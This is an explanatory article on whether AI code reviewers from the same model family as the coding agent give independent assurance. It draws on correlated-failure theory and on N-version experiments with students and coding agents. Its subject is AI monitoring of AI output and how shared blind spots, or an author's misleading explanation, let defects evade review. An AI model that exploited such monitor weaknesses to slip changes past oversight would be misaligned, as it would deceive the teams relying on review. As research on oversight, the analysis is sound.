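# AI review of AI-written code: does a reviewer from the same model family give independent assurance?

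## How AI agents came to review AI-written code

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Most teams do this through a pull request, a page on a hosting service such as GitHub where developers can read the proposed change line by line, comment on it and merge it. According to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, the merge button on a pull request in 2008 stayed inactive until at least one other developer had approved the change. GitHub describes this as a social contract under which "nothing ships until a person is willing to own it". Human reviewers also weigh design trade-offs, teach junior colleagues and ask whether a feature should exist, and GitHub expected people to keep doing those tasks. AI reviewers have taken on the narrower task of finding defects.

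AI agents began reviewing code because other AI systems had begun to write it. A coding agent is a program in which a large language model reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, step by step, until it reports the task complete. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all work this way. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's code output per engineer grew by 200% in a year and that review became a bottleneck. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after Anthropic put its own AI reviewer on nearly all of them. These figures come from a vendor's product announcement and cover its own staff, and the first measures output per engineer, not the share of code that AI writes. They do explain the commercial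 case for AI review, since a second agent is the cheap way to read changes that an agent has written and people have no time to read closely.

### One change, from task to merge

Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a checkout page retry when the payment service does not answer. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends four phases for such work: exploring the code, drafting a plan, implementing it, and committing the result and opening a pull request. Anthropic also advises giving the agent a pass-or-fail check, such as a test suite, so that the agent can keep correcting its work until the check passes. In this example, the agent writes a test with a simulated payment service that refuses the first request and accepts the second, and the new code passes.

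It also has a serious defect that can cause a customer to be charged twice. A real payment service can charge the card but fail to reply in time, and the second attempt then charges it again. The test cannot expose this because the simulated service never charges a card without replying in time.

Once the pull request is open, a server usually runs the tests again, and a reviewer reads the diff, the lines added and removed. With OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*, a developer types a short command in a comment, and Codex posts a review limited to issues in the two highest severity grades. Another comment asks Codex to fix what it found, and it can push the fix to the same branch. *Bugbot*, the review tool from the maker of the Cursor code editor, can start a repair agent without waiting for a request. When that agent writes directly to the branch under review, Cursor limits it to three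 attempts per pull request to prevent loops. Training material from Anthropic describes teams that use a single command to have Claude open the pull request, answer review comments, fix failing checks and push again, until the change needs only the approval of the code owner, the person or team responsible for those files. In such a setup, a person may write the task and give the final approval but read little in between.

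### What an approval is supposed to establish

An approval is meant as evidence that a change does what the task required and breaks nothing else. The strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewer would have done with a faulty change. The agent in the example opened its pull request because, by its own checks, the work was finished. A reviewer that judged exactly as the author did would approve everything the author submitted, including the double-charge bug, because it would also assume that no response from the payment service meant no payment had gone through. The developer would learn nothing from the approval that they couldn't already infer from the pull request. A second opinion provides assurance only if it could differ from the first on faulty changes. A reviewer that objects to variable names but shares the author's assumption about timeouts would still miss the double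 charge.

A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author is not necessarily that extreme case. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so two readings by one model can differ, and looking for faults in finished code is a different task from writing it. Anthropic describes a one-line change to a production service that looked routine but would have broken the service's authentication. Its AI reviewer flagged the line as critical, and the engineer said they would not have caught it alone. The anecdote shows that an AI review can change an outcome, but not how often this happens when an agent wrote the code, and Anthropic does not say who or what wrote that line. The company's most favourable statistic is that its engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which measures how often the reviewer raises a false alarm, not how many defects it misses.

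### Degrees of distance between author and reviewer

The author model is the model that wrote the change under review, and the reviewer model inspects it and reports defects, corrects it or gives a verdict. A model family is a set of models from one developer that share a training lineage, such as successive versions or different sizes of Claude. In same-model review, the model that wrote the code also reviews it, in either the same session or a new one, while in cross-vendor review a model from a different developer does.

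A model's context is the text available to it when it produces an answer. A fresh-context review takes place in a new session that does not contain the conversation in which the author model wrote the code. A blind spot is a kind of defect that a given model regularly fails to detect. Repeating a review with the same model can catch defects it misses only occasionally, but does little against a blind spot.

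These terms allow a rough ordering of the common arrangements by how far the reviewer is from the author. In the table, "weights" are the numerical parameters, learned during training, that determine how a model responds.

| Reviewer | Has the author's conversation? | Has the author's weights? | Comes from the author's developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author model in the same session | Yes | Yes | Yes |
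| A sub-agent that the author's session starts | Usually not, though that session may write its instructions | Yes, by default | Yes, by default |
| The same model in a new session | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another model of the same family | Usually not | No, but its training is related | Yes |
| Another vendor's model | Usually not | No | No |
| A human | Only if someone supplies it | No | No |

The order is rough because context and weights can vary separately. A developer can paste the author's entire conversation into another vendor's model, or start a sub-agent on a different model from the one that wrote the code. GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent* describes something close to the second arrangement, a critic built into GitHub's command-line agent. The critic receives work mid-session but runs on a model from a different family.

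To separate the reviewer from the author, vendors' instructions most often recommend a fresh context, which is easy to set up. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude will then not be biased towards code it has just written, and a reviewer in a fresh sub-agent sees the diff and the criteria it receives but not the reasoning behind the change. Claude Code's local review command used to run inside the user's conversation, and Anthropic's documentation says it now runs by default as a background sub-agent with its own context. The benefit named there is a practical one, that the review no longer fills up the conversation. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the case for a fresh context more carefully, cautioning that it does not automatically make the reviewer smarter but helps because the reviewer has no earlier approval or narrative to defend.

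That claim covers only the conversation. A reviewer in a fresh context still has the same weights as the author model, so if training left the author with a blind spot for payments that succeed without a reply, the reviewer has it too. A fresh session can also include material from the author. Bugbot reads the existing comments on a pull request before reviewing it. GitHub's documentation says that Copilot's reviewer takes its custom instructions from the branch that contains the change, so one pull request can alter both the code and the guidance for reviewing it.

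### Which models do the reviewing

Code written with OpenAI's or Anthropic's tools is ordinarily reviewed by a model from the same family. Codex's review command uses the current session's model unless the developer chooses another, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. In Claude Code, a sub-agent that a user defines runs by default on the model of the conversation that started it, according to Anthropic. The company's hosted review service runs several agents on a pull request in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem, and then checks their candidate findings against the code's behaviour. Its documentation doesn't specify the model version, but the reviewer is Claude, so changes written by Claude Code are reviewed within the same family.

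With other products, customers often cannot tell which model reviews their code. GitHub describes Copilot's reviewer as a "carefully tuned mix of models", does not name them and does not let users switch. The mix may include models that an organisation has not enabled for Copilot's chat. Cursor's documentation for Bugbot does not name the review model either, though it states that the repair agent uses the developer's default model. CodeRabbit, which sells review as its main product, states in *Pull Request Reviews* that it analyses code with multiple AI models. OpenAI describes CodeRabbit as powered by OpenAI models, while Anthropic's *Code review platform* lists the same product as powered by Claude. A team that buys a reviewer from a separate company may therefore be buying a second reading by the model that wrote its code.

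### Whether the verdict can count

Many repositories require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge. Until recently, GitHub's instructions stated that Copilot "always" left its review as a comment, which did not count as an approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced that Copilot can submit an approval that counts as a colleague's would, if administrators allow it. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready. The approval option is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can restrict it to certain file paths, and a new commit cancels any approval from Copilot. GitHub's documentation still warns that Copilot may miss problems and advises users to add a human review, but that review becomes voluntary when a team turns the option on.

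CodeRabbit offers a similar step, also off by default. Its tool can approve a change on its own once no required comment thread remains open, it has reviewed the latest commit, the pre-merge checks pass and the change stays within the configured risk limits. CodeRabbit notes that a team that also wants a human review must enforce it through its hosting service's rules. Pull request authors can use the tool's approval command on their own work unless a team changes a setting introduced in the 1 October changelog entry (CodeRabbit, 2026).

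The other vendors' reviewers do not approve pull requests. Anthropic writes that its reviewer won't because "that's still a human call". The reviewer also never blocks a merge, since the status it posts is always neutral, but a team can write a script that reads the number of serious findings from that status and blocks the merge. Bugbot's check reports success when it finds nothing and, by default, a neutral result when it finds something. Requiring the check before a merge therefore ensures only that Bugbot ran, unless the team sets unresolved findings to count as a failure. OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests* describes Codex as an additional signal before human approval.

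GitHub already has one rule requiring independent review of code written by Copilot. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, a developer who asks Copilot to write a pull request may approve it, but that approval does not count towards the required number, so someone else must approve it. The announcement of Copilot's approvals includes no matching restriction for changes written by Copilot's own agent, and no information on whether the author and reviewer ran on the same model.

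Whether such a restriction would be worth having is an empirical question, and GitHub has published arguments on both sides. Its essay on review says that language models are "particularly good at catching the sorts of mistakes that LLMs make". Its page on the rubber duck critic says it uses a second model family because a different model is less likely to share the first one's blind spots. Neither page provides measurements. The first question is whether an author and a reviewer from the same model family fail on the same changes more often than their separate error rates would predict. If they do, the second question is what would reduce that overlap: a new conversation, different instructions, a different developer's model, or a check that does not depend on a model's judgement.

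## What independence is worth, and how to measure it

A defective change reaches the shared code only if the author model writes the defect and the reviewer model then fails to report it. The escape rate, the share of all changes that are both defective and approved, is the product of two probabilities:

escape rate = P(defect) × P(reviewer misses it, given a defect this author makes)

Suppose an author model submits 1,000 changes, 100 of them defective, and the reviewer misses 30% of bugs collected from many sources. If that rate held for this author, 30 defective changes would get through. But most of this author's defects may be of kinds the reviewer tends to miss. If the reviewer misses 60% of this author's defects, 60 get through, even though the author's defect rate and the reviewer's general miss rate are unchanged.

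*Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) derives a formula for the expected number of faults left in a program after any fault-finding procedure. The formula multiplies the expected number of faults present by the procedure's average miss probability, with each possible fault weighted by its probability of being present. Suppose a reviewer misses 70% of defects involving timeouts and retries and 20% of all others. If timeouts and retries account for a fifth of the bugs in the test collection, the reviewer's miss rate there is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 30%. If they account for four-fifths of an author model's defects, its miss rate on that model's code is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 60%. Because of this weighting, a miss rate published for an AI reviewer depends on whose bugs were in the test.

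With the same numbers, a change has a 10% chance of being defective before review. A reviewer that passes every sound change and misses 30% of the defects approves 930 of 1,000 changes, of which 3.2% are defective, so its approval cuts the risk by about two-thirds. With a 60% miss rate, it approves 960, of which 6.3% are defective, so its approval cuts the risk by little more than a third. Counting defects also treats them as equally harmful, but a procedure can find many small faults and still do little for reliability. Littlewood and colleagues therefore repeat the derivation with each fault weighted by how often it makes the program fail in use.

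Two failures are statistically independent if knowing that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. In the example, the reviewer would let 30 defective changes through if its failures were independent of the author's, and correlation adds another 30. But independence is valuable only for its effect on the miss rate. A reviewer that shares none of the author's weaknesses but misses 80% of all defects would let 80 through.

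### Why programs written separately fail together

Engineers of safety-critical systems faced a similar problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run in parallel, and the system uses the majority output. The method borrows from hardware, where engineers can often treat the failures of duplicate components as independent. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum, showed why software versions should not be expected to fail independently even when the teams never communicate.

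Their model starts from the fact that some inputs are harder to handle correctly than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. If two programmers work separately, the probability that both programs fail on that particular input is θ(x) × θ(x). A user does not know in advance which input will arrive, so the overall probability of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives:

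P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs. E[θ]² is the joint failure rate under independence, and Var(θ), the variance of difficulty, is the excess over that rate. The variance is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise.

The excess can be large. Suppose the failure probability θ is 0.01 on 90% of cases and 0.41 on the other 10%. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.41 = 0.05, so if the two programs failed independently, both would fail on 0.05² = 0.0025 of cases. In fact both fail on 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169 of cases, nearly seven times as many. If one program fails, the probability that the other also fails is 0.0169 / 0.05, or about 34%, because the first failure is evidence that the case is hard.

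This argument holds even if the programmers did not copy each other's work, share training or have any contact. Some tasks are harder for everyone, so if two AI models fail on the same tasks more often than they would by chance, the overlap alone does not show that a common lineage caused it.

A low failure rate does not remove the problem of shared failures either. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a distribution in which about 99% of inputs caused no program to fail and the average program failed on 2 inputs in 10,000. If the versions failed independently, a majority vote among five would bring the failure probability below one in a billion. With the assumed variation in difficulty, reaching that level would take seventeen versions.

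In *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Littlewood (2004) call the model essentially conceptual because its parameters are difficult to estimate. With human programmers, estimating θ(x) would mean commissioning the same program many times. Estimating it for a language model is much cheaper, because a researcher can give the language model the same task a hundred times and count the failures. In these terms, a blind spot is a case where a reviewer's probability of failure is close to 1.

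### What changes when the second method is different

The variance appears in the formula because both programs come from the same population and find the same inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions produced by different methods, A and B, each with its own pattern of difficulty:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

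The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if A's hard cases tend to be easy for B. Suppose B also fails on 41% of its hardest tenth of cases and 1% of the rest, but its hardest tenth shares no cases with A's. On the 20% of cases that are hard for one of them, the joint failure probability is 0.41 × 0.01, and on the other 80% it is 0.01 × 0.01. The average is 0.0009, below the 0.0025 expected if their failures were independent.

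Partial overlap removes much of this advantage. If half of B's hard cases are also hard for A, the probability that both fail is 0.0089, which is more than three times the independent value but about half the value for two versions produced by the same method. A reviewer from a second vendor could plausibly fall anywhere in this range, and a team can't tell where from the vendor's name.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) compared programs written by humans and by language models on three programming problems and found that the two groups often struggled with different test cases. Pairing a model's program with a human's improved reliability by factors of about 2.3, 8.2 and 15.2 on the three problems. Raising the models' temperature, the setting that controls randomness in their output, made their programs more varied but did not change those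 factors.

Littlewood and colleagues admit that negative covariance may be unlikely between separately built programs, but they consider real gains from diversity more plausible in fault-finding. They illustrate this with an experiment in which students looked for eight faults planted in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it. In one program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers 49%, but they missed different ones. For example, 15% of readers and 94% of testers missed one fault, while 81% of readers and 28% of testers missed another. From these rates, the researchers calculated that two readings would leave 25.3% of the faults undetected, two rounds of testing 32.9%, and one of each 17.9%. The mixed pair would leave 21.7% if the two methods missed faults independently.

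In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but combining the two methods still left fewer faults (19.9%) than repeating either one (23.5% and 28.2%). A second check can therefore be worth having even if it isn't fully independent. The evidence is limited, since there were only sixteen planted faults and the researchers calculated the results of the combinations rather than observing them. They also note that when one method is much better than the other, repeating the better one can beat combining them, even with negative covariance.

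The same formula applies to an author and a reviewer. Each task has a chance that the author gets it wrong and a chance that the reviewer would miss the resulting defect. The escape rate is the product of the averages of these two chances over all tasks, plus their covariance. If the 30% in the opening example is the reviewer's average over all tasks, the escape rate is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.03 = 0.06, and the covariance of 0.03 accounts for the 30 additional escapes per 1,000 changes.

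The formula assumes that the two models fail independently on any single task, given its difficulty. This is reasonable for programmers who never meet, but not for a reviewer that has read the author's explanation. For example, if the author comments that no reply from the payment service means no payment was made, the reviewer may miss the double charge it would otherwise have noticed. This influence adds to whatever the two models already have in common.

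### Measuring overlap between models

In most research on correlated failure, researchers give several models the same tasks, record each model's failures, and compare the overlap with what chance would produce. They don't observe escapes. The table applies two common measures, the co-failure z-score and the φ correlation, to four invented pairs of models. Its last column gives the share of the author model's failed tasks that the second model also failed.

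| Test cases | Author model fails | Second model fails | Both fail | z-score | φ | Author's failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 9.6 | 0.31 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 500 | 170 | 30.5 | 0.31 | 34% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.44 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 10 | 13.8 | 0.44 | 20% |

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) calculates the z-score for each pair of programs. Two programs that independently fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests would share F₁ × F₂ / T failures on average. The z-score is the observed number of shared failures minus this expected number, divided by the standard deviation expected under independence. For the pair in the top row, the expected number is 2.5, the observed number is 17 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so z is 9.6.

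A large z-score is strong evidence against independence, but it does not measure the size of the overlap. The pair tested on 10,000 cases overlaps exactly as much as the pair in the top row, yet its score is three times as high because it was tested on more cases. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) shows a similar effect in its repeat of the classic Knight-Leveson experiment on N-version programming, this time with AI agents. Its pooled z-score is based on the number of test cases on which at least two programs fail. Among all 48 programs there were 429 such cases and z was 29. Among the 13 written in Pascal there were 419, but z was 253 because a smaller group should produce far fewer such cases by chance.

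The pairwise z-score also rests on the assumption that all tests are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee showed to be implausible. A positive score can therefore result from some tests being harder than others, rather than from anything specific to the two models. Nogueira and colleagues acknowledge this and analyse ordinary inputs separately from edge cases (inputs at the limits of what the problem allows). This is only a partial correction, because tests within each group still vary in difficulty.

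The φ correlation measures how closely two models' pass-fail records match. It is 1 if they fail on exactly the same tests and close to 0 if there is no association, and it does not grow with the number of tests. However, φ is the same whichever model wrote the code, while in review it matters which model is the author. In the third row of the table, the second model fails wherever the author model fails, and in the fourth it fails on only a fifth of those cases, but φ is 0.44 in both. φ also cannot be calculated for a program that never fails, so Ron and colleagues had to leave out 615 of their 761 pairs of programs in different languages. Their φ values therefore describe only pairs in which both programs had failures.

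Nogueira and colleagues also measure how much benefit is lost to correlation. Their "redundancy effectiveness" is the gain in reliability from majority voting, divided by the gain that independent failures would have allowed. On contest-style programming problems, groups of three programs achieved 0.43 of the possible gain and groups of five achieved 0.44, while groups from a single model achieved less than 0.3. The ratio doesn't measure the share of a reviewer's value that survives correlation, because one correct objection can stop a merge, whereas one correct vote out of three loses.

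### Measuring whether models make the same mistake

Two models can fail on the same task without making the same mistake. For example, both may write a faulty payment function, one charging twice and the other never charging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer. It counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models would agree on most questions simply by being right. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the average pair agreed about 60% of the time, compared with a third for random choice. On another, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

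The measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. A pair that is wrong together on one question in a thousand can score the same as a pair that is wrong together on one in three. Random choice is also a low baseline, because question writers usually include a wrong option that looks right, and unrelated models might both choose it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that uses all the answers and adjusts for accuracy. They call it CAPA, and it has the form:

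similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two unrelated models that have the same accuracies as these two and spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on about 65% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 75%, their CAPA similarity is 0.28. An older measure, error consistency, is based only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two models that miss the same questions count as perfectly similar even if they give different wrong answers. CAPA counts those different answers as disagreement.

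This refinement is of limited use for code. Goel and colleagues restricted their study to multiple-choice questions because there is still no precise way to compare free text, and with only two outcomes, such as pass and fail, CAPA reduces to error consistency. A high score on multiple-choice questions may suggest that two models approach programming similarly, but it can't be converted into an escape rate.

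### Comparing what reviewers report

Two other measures use the reviews themselves. The Jaccard overlap of two reviewers' findings is the number of findings that both report divided by the number that at least one reports. If each reports ten problems and four are the same, the overlap is 4 / 16 = 0.25. Low overlap can come from different false alarms as well as from different real defects. Two sessions of the same model can also differ, so overlap between models from different vendors should be compared with overlap between repeated runs of one model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports reviews of two targets by nine combinations of model and reviewing perspective. The reviewers' findings were not validated as defects, so the paper treats it as an untested hypothesis that changing the model and changing the perspective complement each other.

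Union recall is the share of real defects that at least one reviewer reports. For two reviewers with 70% recall each, it is 70% if they miss the same defects, 91% if their misses are independent, and 100% if they never miss the same one. Of the measures discussed so far, it is the closest to what a team wants to know, but it requires a complete list of the real defects, which usually means planting them or using bugs that developers later fixed. It also ignores false alarms, so adding a reviewer never lowers it, even if that reviewer's reports are mostly false alarms. A gain from adding a second model may also mean only that the second model is a better reviewer than the first, which is the capability confound.

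### Writing errors and review misses

Measures based on solving tasks show that two models fail to produce correct answers to the same problems, but not that they would miss the same faults when reviewing an existing answer. A model may write a retry loop that charges twice and still recognise the problem when told to check such a loop for repeated side effects. Goel and colleagues point to research on tasks where checking a solution is easier than producing one. A reviewer can also overlook a defect it would never have written, because the change is long or the relevant code lies outside the diff.

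The two rates can differ widely. For example, a reviewer given the same tasks might have made the same mistake in 70 of 100 defective changes. If it overlooks half of those 70 when reading and a tenth of the other 30, it misses 38 in total. A study of writing errors would find a 70% overlap, even though the reviewer's miss rate is 38%.

*Variation in Verification* (2025) gives a further reason not to treat a reviewer's false alarms and misses as interchangeable. It tested how well language models judge whether solutions to problems are correct. The difficulty of a problem mainly affected how often the models rejected correct solutions (false alarms), and had no consistent relationship with how often they accepted incorrect ones (misses). The models often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one under review, and the paper traces many of the false alarms to cases where the model's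 own solution was wrong.

A reviewer that compares code with its own solution will miss an error if it made the same mistake as the model that wrote the code. If its solution is wrong in a different way, it will probably notice a mismatch, though it may reject the code for a bad reason. How often the two models agree on wrong answers may therefore predict review misses better than the number of tasks on which both fail.

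Kim and colleagues calculated an extreme case in which one model acts as judge and its answers are the key for marking other models. Wrong answers that matched the key counted as correct, which inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge. But this procedure treats judging as only comparing answers, and a real reviewer can also follow the code line by line or run it. Goel and colleagues found that models judging free-text answers gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. So similarity in answering does carry over to judging to some extent, at least for exam questions.

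For code, the direct test is to give reviewers defective changes by known author models and count the misses. The test needs at least two authors and two reviewers. Suppose model A misses 60% of the defects in its own code and 30% of those in model B's. If model B misses 55% of the defects in A's code and 25% of those in its own, then A's defects are harder to find, and shared weights don't explain the difference. If B instead misses 30% of the defects in A's code and 60% of those in its own, each model is worse at reviewing its own code. With only one reviewer, we couldn't tell these explanations apart.

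## Do different models make the same mistakes?

The best-known evidence that separately written programs fail on the same inputs comes from human programmers. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program from students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine. The program checks simulated radar data against fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult any reference book but could not discuss the project with one another.

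Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers drew a new set of tests for each one, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran each program on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of the 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

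The failures of some pairs of programs overlapped almost completely. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. In their preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault affected programs from both universities, so working at different institutions did not prevent programmers from making the same errors.

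About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. One of these shared faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle measured at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these values. The oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. The same misunderstanding can produce different failure counts depending on the code around it.

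Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. The original paper rejected independence only for this one application. It warned that a system of several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but did not claim that the method never works. The programs were also short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Experience did not obviously help, though, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

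### The same specification, given to coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with coding agents instead of students. They kept the original specification, the screening with 200 tests and the million random inputs. They used 23 models in five agents: Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and OpenCode, which ran Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma models. The newest models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model made one attempt at the program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Twelve attempts did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer during screening. That left 48 programs for the main test.

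| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the worst program, per million inputs | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs also failed together more often than independence allows, by a factor of 3.7 compared with about 10 for the students. It would be wrong to conclude that agents fail more independently than people. The count treats an input on which two programs fail the same as one on which twenty fail, and the agents' failures were heavily concentrated on the same inputs. At least two of the Python programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the figure was also 419 for the Rust programs and for the Pascal programs. Only 429 inputs caused any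 joint failure at all, so at least 399 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. (Shape of Code gives slightly higher counts for each language, between 424 and 426.)

The expected figure of 115 is also less informative because about 85 of those joint failures involve the worst program, which fails so often that it overlaps with others by chance. If the 13 Pascal programs had failed independently, fewer than three joint failures would be expected among them.

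Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs using the φ correlation and found that changing the agent reduced the overlap somewhat. Leaving out programs that never failed, they could measure 52 pairs written with the same agent and 158 written with different agents. The two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 (65%) of the same-agent pairs and in 87 (55%) of the cross-agent pairs. Failures were not positively correlated in 6 (12%) of the same-agent pairs and 50 (32%) of the cross-agent pairs.

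These percentages are less reliable than 210 pairs might suggest, because all the pairs come from the same 21 programs. Programs from the same agent also don't always come from the same model family. A Qwen program and a Gemma program count as a same-agent pair because both ran in OpenCode. A Gemma program and a Gemini program count as a cross-agent pair, although Google developed both models. Capability also confounds the comparison, because none of the eleven Codex programs in the main test failed. A team that paired Codex with any other agent would have seen no joint failures on this task, but only because Codex had solved it.

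### One mistake that many agents made

Most of the agents' failures came from two of the fifteen conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that covers the three points and compare its radius with the given one. Many agents instead calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same if the triangle formed by the points has no obtuse angle. If it has one, the smallest covering circle has the triangle's longest side as its diameter, and the circumcircle is larger.

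The points (0, 0), (8, 0) and (4, 1) form a very flat triangle. A circle of radius 4 around (4, 0) covers them all, since the third point is one unit from its centre. The circumcircle has its centre at (4, −7.5) and a radius of 8.5. If the allowed radius is 5, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

Ron and colleagues include an example of Pascal code written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The code first checks that no two points are further apart than the diameter of the allowed circle. The flat triangle passes this check because its longest side is 8 and the diameter is 10. The code then calculates the circumcircle and gives the wrong answer. The code looks careful, and a reader who doesn't think about obtuse triangles could easily accept it.

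Random tests are also unlikely to expose the error, because it matters only when the triangle is obtuse and the allowed radius lies between the two circles' radii. The Rust programs failed only on these two conditions, so all 419 of their joint failures must come from them. A fault that affects 419 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of showing up in 200 random tests.

A reviewer model that compared the code with its own circumcircle solution would find no mismatch. The experiment did not test whether such a model would notice the error by reading the code.

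### What a majority vote removed

Despite the shared failures, Ron and colleagues regard their results as strong evidence for N-version programming. They formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and took the majority answer on every input. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the groups, 68% had no failures, compared with 56% of the single programs.

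However, one bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program mean. Its 10,469 failures contribute 218 to the mean of 387, and the other 47 programs average 173. When only one program is wrong, a majority vote almost always overrules it, so much of the fall from 387 to 131 comes from outvoting that bad program.

The number of failures left after voting is about what a single shared fault would produce. If 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, 31.3% of all three-program groups would contain at least two of those programs, so groups would fail on an average of about 131 inputs. The worst groups failed on exactly 419 inputs. Voting therefore removed errors found in only one program but kept the shared error wherever at least two of the three programs had it.

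The same estimate gives a rough idea of how much a second solution could add to a review. Suppose a team has one of the 18 faulty programs and compares its output with that of a program chosen at random from the other 47. In 17 of 47 cases (36%), the second program has the same fault, so the comparison doesn't expose it. In the other 64%, the two programs disagree on the affected inputs, and the team will see the difference if it tests one of them.

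How often that happens depends on how people use the program. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran four of the agents' programs with different random inputs. When the radar points were closer together on average, three of the programs failed more often, at up to 3.9 times the original rate. New random draws from the original distribution changed the number of failures by only 10–20%. A fault shared by several models may therefore be rare in a test but much more common in use.

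### Twelve models and 224 problems

Results from a single specification cannot establish how common such overlap is. Nogueira and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems, using five languages and three styles of prompt. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five programs per problem. The researchers selected the 224 problems from 1,651 by removing those that were too easy, too hard or too short to reveal much about how models differ. They also discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests, much as an N-version project would screen out versions that obviously do not work.

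When groups of three of the remaining programs decided by majority vote, reliability improved 43% as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The next table separates groups whose programs had the same model, language or prompt style from groups that mixed them.

| Feature | All three programs share it | At least two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
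| Prompt style | 0.41 | 0.44 |

Mixing models made the biggest difference, and all twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with copies of themselves. But mixed groups still lost 56% of the possible gain, compared with 73% for groups from a single model, so about three-quarters of the loss remained. Mixed groups could include two programs from the same model, or models from the same developer, so the 44% of the gain they achieved may understate what models from fully separate vendors would achieve.

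Changing the prompt style appears to have done little to change a model's weaknesses when writing code. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and another for an unconventional or creative solution, but programs written under different prompts failed together almost as often as programs written under the same one.

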